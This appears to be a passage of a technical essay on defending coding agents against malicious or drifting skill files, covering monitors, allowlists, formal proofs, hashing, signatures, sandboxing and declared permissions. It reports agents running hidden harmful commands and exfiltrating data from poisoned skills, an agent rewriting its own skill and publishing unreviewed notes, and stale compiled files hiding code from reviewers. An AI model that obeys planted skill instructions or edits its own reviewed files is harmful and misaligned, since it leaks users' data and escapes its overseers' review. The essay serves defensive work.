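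A monitor that can intervene while a program runs can enforce some rules that no scanner can decide. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. The monitor only has to recognise an attempted write and stop it, without predicting whether one will ever happen. Similarly, a monitor could let the Goldbach program run for years and block the deletion if the program ever attempted it.

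This works only if the monitor can observe the event in time. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks information from one that lacks computing power. For example, a Claude Code hook that receives the `python3` command lacks information about an upload inside the script, and more computing power wouldn't provide it.

Confidentiality is also hard to monitor. Suppose a program has to behave exactly as it would if a secret file didn't exist. To detect a violation, the monitor would have to compare the real run with one that never took place. Hamlen and colleagues point out that defenders can avoid the comparison by altering the program so that its list of files omits the secret one. The program then can't react to the file, and its behavior stays the same if it would have ignored the file anyway. Similarly, for the release-notes skill, removing customers' names from the change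 descriptions before the agent reads them would protect the names even if nobody could say what the skill would have done with them.

### A list of programs that are safe to admit

A marketplace doesn't have to classify every program. In Pérez-Acle's notation, let P be the set of all safe programs and O the smaller set that the marketplace is obliged to admit. It needs a set A, with a membership test that a machine can carry out, such that

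O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The set A then contains everything the marketplace must admit and nothing it must refuse. A may or may not contain other safe programs. If the marketplace insists on admitting every safe program, O equals P and the puzzle argument applies again. If it promises to admit only scripts of a simple form, the task can be easy.

The Linux kernel already does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that users can load only if a verifier can prove them safe. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite a harmless program before the verifier accepts it. A skill marketplace might likewise admit only scripts that read and write nothing but the draft, start no other program and never use the network. A formatting script without the spelling check could pass, but version 5 of the release-notes skill would fail because it publishes the notes.

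A crude list of permitted programs can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple type and listed only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. The list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Real programs are far larger, though programmers can write them to fit the list.

Another way around Rice's theorem is to restrict the language. In McCann's system, which comes from McCann's own company, a program can calculate freely but can't act on the outside world. It can only submit a short description of each proposed action, and the surrounding software allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The software can check whether the address in one request is approved, even though no general method can determine whether a program will only ever contact approved addresses. McCann supports the design with 454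 computer-checked theorems, including one stating that no action bypasses the check.

The check cannot catch an unwanted action that its rules allow. If the rules allow uploads to the team's website, the software will let version 5 publish the notes even when the user wanted to read a draft first.

### How often the limit matters

These impossibility results all concern the worst case. To see how common hard cases are among ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of the 2.2 million programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and at every length the typical unsafe program broke the rule between its second and sixth step.

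Longer programs needed longer tests. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the same 24-instruction programs, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two programs and a 128-step test missed none. (These figures leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle couldn't establish.)

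Confidentiality tests of 64 steps or more still failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and longer tests did not help. In the cases that Pérez-Acle examined, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one run was ahead whenever the test stopped and the outputs looked different.

Random programs are a poor model of a marketplace, where an attacker chooses what to upload and can delay the harm. Still, the simulations suggest that undecidability is rarely why a checker fails on a program nobody designed to defeat it. The sandbox misses described earlier had more ordinary causes, such as an agent that ignored the harmful instruction, so a vendor can't excuse low recall by citing the halting problem.

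### Proofs about particular programs

The theorems don't rule out proofs about individual programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. This kind of work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

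A fuzz test runs a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes, but it can't try every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 such test programs exit normally on all inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

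Most laptops and servers use other processors. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof for x86, a much more widely used family. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program from start to finish. It also applies to the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

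Given these results, skill authors could plausibly supply proofs with their scripts. But a proof establishes only what its specification states, so a script proven never to crash could still publish every customer's name. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

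For the original formatting script, without the spelling check, a more useful specification might read:

- For every draft under one megabyte, the script finishes.
- It reads and changes no file of the user's except notes.md.
- It starts no other program and opens no network connection.

This covers two prohibitions and a response rule, and no general checker exists for rules of these kinds. A proof may still be quite easy for one short script, because the script probably goes through the draft once, line by line, and a draft has a finite number of lines. But the proof would need a model of Python and of the exact library version the script uses. If the agent rewrites the script, as it did in version 3, someone has to write a new proof.

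### Why instructions have no fixed effect

A proof about the script holds no matter which model runs it, but there is no comparable proof for the text in SKILL.md, because that text has no effect until a model interprets it.

In a May 2026 test by Datadog Security Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to run the credential-stealing leaderboard skill. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the same copy of the skill without identifying the theft.

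Opus 4.6 ran with maximum reasoning, but Datadog Security Labs doesn't give the reasoning setting for Opus 4.7 or the number of runs for either model. The agent software may also have changed between the tests. The difference in results could therefore come partly from the settings, and the test doesn't establish that Opus 4.7 is less careful in general. It does show that a refusal in one set-up is weak evidence that an agent will refuse in another. A team that approved its defences after seeing Opus 4.6 refuse could have lost that protection when it switched to Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since released other models, including Opus 5.5, and the team would have to repeat the test with each model it uses.

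A much larger experiment found a similar difference between two products. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) created 2,826 skills that looked harmless but contained a harmful command, and tested them on Google's Gemini CLI and on Qwen Code, another coding agent. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to carry out the command in about 96% of its runs, and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. For commands that send data out, the rates were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code.

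Three language models judged what happened in each run. They agreed on Qwen Code's runs no more often than chance would predict, so the figures for that agent are less certain. But Yang and colleagues also checked the judgements against human labels, and the gap between the two agents remained in both of their estimates.

The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other harmless runs, the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it. A tester who recorded only the outcome might credit the agent with caution when it had missed a command that a more attentive model might follow.

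Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the task and the surrounding text. The rule "Leave out library updates", from version 4 of the release-notes skill, is harmless for most releases, but not when an update fixes a serious security flaw. A reviewer can't label the rule safe or harmful without knowing which changes it will apply to.

This limit differs from the halting problem, because someone who fixes the model, its settings and every word of its input can run it and see what it produces. A reviewer can't fix all of these in advance or test every possibility. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a style guide or a list of code changes can easily be that long.

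Tests therefore only sample what a skill might do. Suppose a skill causes harm in a share p of its runs, and a team sees no harm in n independent test runs. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a common upper limit for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs of the release-notes skill, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 3%, or about 30 in every 1,000 runs. This limit applies only if later runs use the same model and the same mix of tasks and texts as the tests. If someone rewrites the style guide to mislead the agent, the 100 clean runs are almost no evidence that the next run will be clean.

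Proving the script correct doesn't solve this either, because the agent may ignore the script and write its own command. A restriction on what the agent can do holds regardless of how it interprets the instructions. If neither the agent nor the script can obtain the key to the team's website, no wording in the skill can make them use that key to publish the notes.

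## Making sure that what was reviewed is what runs

A team that can't predict everything a skill will do can still make sure that the files it approved are the files that run. It can do this by comparing files, without having to judge anyone's intentions. In the earlier notation, V(S) should determine as much of E(S, u, ρ) as possible, and other measures have to limit the rest.

### Hashing the release-notes skill

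SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same fingerprint.

The release-notes skill needs one change first. A hash of SKILL.md covers the style guide's address but not the page behind it. For the same reason, as Li and colleagues point out, hashes of the skill's own files would have stayed the same throughout the AIR experiment. The author therefore saves a copy of the guide in the folder and rewrites step 1 so that the agent reads the copy. The reviewer reads all three files and stores this record:

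```yaml
skill: release-notes
approved_by: <reviewer>
files:
  SKILL.md: sha256:<hash 1>
  scripts/format_notes.py: sha256:<hash 2>
  references/style-guide.md: sha256:<hash 3>
```

Before each run, a program that the agent can't modify carries out four steps:

1. List every file in the folder, including hidden ones, and stop if any is missing or isn't in the record.
2. Hash each file and compare the result with the record.
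3. If everything matches, load the same copies that it has just checked.
4. Otherwise, refuse to run the skill and show the reviewer what changed.

Without step 1, an added `setup.md` would go unnoticed. Step 3 prevents a file from changing between the check and the run.

This check would have stopped the skill after each of the agent's edits in versions 2 to 5 until someone reviewed the edit. It doesn't cover the list of recent changes, which is new each time, or the Markdown library, which is outside the folder. For the library, Python's installer can require a recorded hash for every package it installs, including each package's dependencies.

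The record also needs protection. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile, which lists the exact content installed, with a hash for each skill and another over the whole list. The hash over the whole list reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can edit the list can also recalculate the hash. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses a keyed hash, which is better because nobody can forge it without a secret key, provided the agent can't read that key. For a small team, it may be simplest to keep the record somewhere the agent can't write.

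### What a signature adds

A matching hash proves that the content is the same as when someone recorded the hash. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed that content. Neither proves that the skill is harmless, because a reviewer can approve a harmful file and a publisher can sign one. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a stolen key or an old version with a known flaw.

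NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers the whole skill folder. Strict verification fails if anyone has added a file since signing. NVIDIA recommends signing a skill only after a scan and a review, and states that a signature doesn't prove a skill is safe.

If Paperclip had signed its skills before the July 2026 campaign, the attacker's exact copies would still have passed a signature check on July 5, because copying a folder also copies its signature. From July 11, the check would have failed for any signed folder that contained the new setup document. Signatures would therefore have helped when the skills became dangerous, but only for users who ran the check again after an update.

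### Support in late 2026

*Skills registry threat models* (June 2026) found that lockfiles, where they existed, typically recorded a skill's name and version but not its content. Some registries calculated a hash for each file but never sent it to the user's machine. Signed evidence of a skill's origin was mostly absent.

Several products now offer part of what is needed. GitHub (2026) released a preview of a command, `gh skill`, that installs a skill from a chosen tag (a named version) or commit (an exact recorded state of the files). A tag can normally be moved to different content, but GitHub also lets publishers make releases immutable, so even administrators can't alter them. The command stores the source and a hash of the original folder in the header of SKILL.md. The hash stays with the skill when it is copied, but anyone who can edit the file can change the hash. Adding the hash also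 changes SKILL.md, so a reviewer should hash the installed copy, not the original.

Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins, the packages that can deliver skills, had neither version pinning nor a content hash. By November, Anthropic's *Plugin marketplaces* mentioned two optional settings for a plugin's source, `ref` and `sha`. Red Hat's warning still matters where a marketplace's owner omits these settings.

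According to its *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw records hashes at installation and compares them before an update. It can also attach an exact revision of a skill from a user's personal library to a session. The agent library LangChain accepts a branch or tag as the source of a marketplace, but not a commit.

| Tool | What it can fix or verify | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `gh skill` | A tag or commit, with a recorded folder hash | Without a chosen version, it installs the latest release or, failing that, the default branch |
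| Claude Code marketplaces | A plugin's source, through `ref` or `sha` | Optional, and the marketplace's owner decides |
| OpenClaw | Files at update; an exact revision for a session | Skills the agent has learned still change at once |
| LangChain | A branch or tag | Either can later refer to different content |
| NVIDIA's signed skills | The whole folder and its signer | The user has to run the check |

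According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, pinning a skill from ClawHub protects it from updates and forced reinstallation. This keeps new versions out, but it isn't the same as comparing the files with an approved hash before each run. A team could build this stricter check in Claude Code with hooks, as long as the check also covers skills that users start by typing their names.

### Compiled files and execution-aware validation

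Hashing every file doesn't show that a reviewer understood every file. Python can run a compiled copy of a program module in place of the readable source, and a skill may include both. If the two differ, someone who read only the source has approved code that won't run. *PyCache Trap* (October 2026) found that seven existing scanners missed nearly all such mismatches, and proposed a defence called execution-aware validation (EAV).

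EAV first maps which files the agent's machine could select. It starts with the instructions, follows them to scripts, and then follows the scripts to the modules and compiled files they load. The map also shows where one file writes data that another reads. Let R be the set of files that some task could reach and T the set that EAV has validated. The requirement is

R ⊆ T.

Source files can enter T through direct inspection. To check a compiled file, EAV compiles the inspected source with the same version of Python and compares the result with that file. It ignores file names and line numbers but compares the operations and every fixed value, so a changed web address counts as a mismatch.

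In a test on 100 skills with mismatched files and 100 with legitimate compiled files, this comparison detected all 100 mismatches and raised no false alarms on the 86 legitimate files it could check. The other 14 had no source to compile. EAV blocks such files by policy, so it rejected 14% of the legitimate set.

The full system also looks for harmful behaviour in text, code and images. On 500 malicious skills of five kinds and 200 harmless ones, it had 92.8% recall and a false-positive rate of 10.0%. Recall was 100% for mismatched compiled files and between 89% and 94% for the other four kinds. False alarms would be a serious burden in a marketplace, because if 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the earlier calculation, only about one alarm in 68 would be real. The comparison of compiled files is much more reliable than the full system, and a marketplace could adopt it separately. The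 comparison takes about two milliseconds per skill, while the full system takes 15.6 seconds on a mixed workload.

EAV can't trace every way a skill can load a file. It doesn't support some custom loading methods. In a test of 50 skills that combined such a method with a compiled file without source, the comparison produced no result for any of them, though EAV's policy of blocking compiled files without source still applies. EAV may also fail to resolve addresses and file names that a program calculates while running. It only marks these for review, which doesn't by itself make the verdict "harmful", so a marketplace that checks only the verdict could miss them. The tests covered Python 3.11, and other languages would need their own version of the comparison.

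Often it is easier to discard the supplied compiled files and rebuild them from the reviewed source. In the paper's repair test, this removed the mismatched code from all 99 skills that contained any. The release-notes skill needs no compiled files.

### Read-only folders

Making the skill's folder read-only prevents changes during a run, which a hash check would detect only at the next one. This matters because a skill can write new instructions while it runs and then have the agent follow them, which is why Ji and colleagues test more than the delivered files. In a read-only folder, the agent couldn't have saved its own copy of the style guide in version 2 or rewritten the script in version 3. It could still save the draft notes, which belong in the project folder.

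The operating system or sandbox has to enforce the read-only restriction, because an agent with its user's permissions can usually remove a read-only mark from a folder. Enforcing it also stops Python from storing compiled modules next to the source, as it sometimes does, where a strict signature check would report them as unsigned files.

An agent can still write instructions somewhere else and read them later, for example in permanent memory or configuration files. VirusTotal recommends requiring explicit user approval before an agent writes to these files. Li and colleagues would also make the configuration files read-only in normal operation, which should interfere with few legitimate skills because few need to edit them.

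### A ban on remote code, and Chrome's precedent

Browser extensions posed a similar problem for Google, because an extension could pass review and later download different code. Under Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, the Chrome Web Store requires an extension's package to contain all the code it executes. An extension may not load a script from a server or run downloaded text as code. It also may not include an interpreter that runs complex commands from a server, even if the commands arrive as data. It may still download images, synchronise a user's data, or fetch a settings file that switches built-in features on and off.

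The rule about interpreters is the most relevant to skills, since an agent that follows instructions on a web page is very close to being an interpreter. A ban that covered only scripts would still allow step 1 of the original release-notes skill. A useful ban would also have to cover remote *instructions*, so the author would have to include the style guide in the folder.

How much safer the ban has made Chrome is hard to tell because Manifest V3 also changed other things, including how extensions filter network traffic. The ban gives reviewers the code that will run, but they still have to recognise harm in it. In December 2024, attackers deceived an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and published a malicious update to its Chrome extension. Cyberhaven says the update passed the store's review.

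The ban would affect many existing skills. Li and colleagues cite a count by AIR in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Skill developers could fix some of these by saving a copy of the instructions. Other skills describe services that change often, so a saved copy would soon mislead the agent.

### Declarations that the software enforces

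A capability declaration lists what a skill may do, and enforcement means that the software blocks everything else. The standard's "allowed-tools" field doesn't do this reliably. For the release-notes skill, an enforced declaration might permit the agent to:

- read the project's change history and the skill's own folder;
- write notes.md;
- run the formatting script without network access.

Version 5 would fail when the script tried to publish the notes, regardless of its instructions. The network restriction has to apply to the script itself, not only to the agent's tool calls.

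*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses such declarations to determine which actions need human approval. The agent software fixes a skill's verification level at the start of a session, and the skill may not change while it runs. The user must approve every irreversible action an unverified skill takes, but for a verified skill, only actions outside its verified declaration. This could considerably reduce the number of approval prompts without giving the skill unlimited authority.

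A declaration gives little protection if the author can extend it without the user's approval. *Skills registry threat models* reports that when an update adds a password or access key to the list of secrets a skill needs, most agent software accepts it without asking the user again. EAV's approach to web addresses is safer because nothing in a skill can add to the lists of permitted sites. The scanner's operator keeps one list of sites from which a skill may download packages and another, empty by default, of sites to which it may send data. EAV uses these lists only to judge files, so a firewall or sandbox would still have to enforce them during a run.

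Very detailed permissions can also produce too many requests, and Li and colleagues warn that users who see too many start approving all of them unread, as happened with early versions of Android. Even a narrow declaration doesn't prevent mistakes that stay within its limits. Version 4, for example, uses only permissions that the skill needs anyway, but it leaves security fixes out of the notes.

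### Skills that have to change

These measures interfere with some of the most useful things about skills. An author can't release a correction immediately, an agent can't apply a lesson as soon as it learns it, and a skill that works with live data can't have all its content approved in advance. These three cases call for different solutions.

The obvious way to handle updates is to review each change. If a team uses 50 skills that each change once a month, and each review takes ten minutes, reviews would take a little over eight hours a month. Li and colleagues suggest asking for new approval only when a change to a skill's behaviour exceeds a set threshold. But even a four-word edit, such as "Leave out library updates", can matter a great deal.

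*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes giving each part of a skill a fingerprint that stays similar when someone rephrases a prompt or renames a function. A reviewer could use a match to find the approved version to compare with the new one. The paper also suggests reusing the earlier verdict for the rewritten skill, which seems much riskier, since a fingerprint designed to ignore small changes might also miss a harmful one. The paper's scoring method still needs validation on skills outside the original set.

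A waiting period takes less work than a review. Some package managers now hold back new versions for 24 to 72 hours so that others have time to notice a problem. This would probably have stopped the Paperclip attacker's two Python packages, but not the altered skills, which took weeks to discover. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

Self-improving agents can keep learning if they write their edits to a separate draft folder. The approved version stays in use until someone reviews the draft and records new hashes. But a busy agent could produce drafts faster than anyone reads them. Some agents made 20 revisions in a single online-shop run, which would take more than three hours to review at ten minutes each. Reviewing the combined changes in one comparison with the last approved version would save most of that time.

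Live data is easier to handle if the skill separates it from instructions. Suppose the style guide's owner often changes the date format and the order of the headings. The team could keep the written guide in the approved folder and download only a small settings file:

```json
{
  "date_format": "day-month-year",
  "first_heading": "fixes"
}
```

A reviewed script would accept only a few listed values for each setting and pass nothing else to the model. The owner could then switch to another listed date format at any time, but couldn't tell the agent to download a program. Chrome's rules similarly allow remote settings for features already in the package. This approach is less flexible, because a new kind of style rule would need a new version of the skill.

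Change descriptions don't fit into a short list of permitted values. Labeling them as untrusted data may help, but the model still reads them as ordinary language and could follow an instruction in one. The most dependable protection for content like this is to confine the skill. It can run without the publishing key or network access and write only to notes.md, and a person can read the draft and publish it.

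Confinement works less well for skills that need wide access. Li and colleagues give the example of a document-processing skill that has to read and write files throughout a project. A sandbox could still limit that skill to one project and block its network access, but it couldn't protect the project's files from a bad edit. The remaining risk is smaller for the release-notes skill. A misleading change description can still spoil the draft, and the person who publishes it has to catch the mistake.
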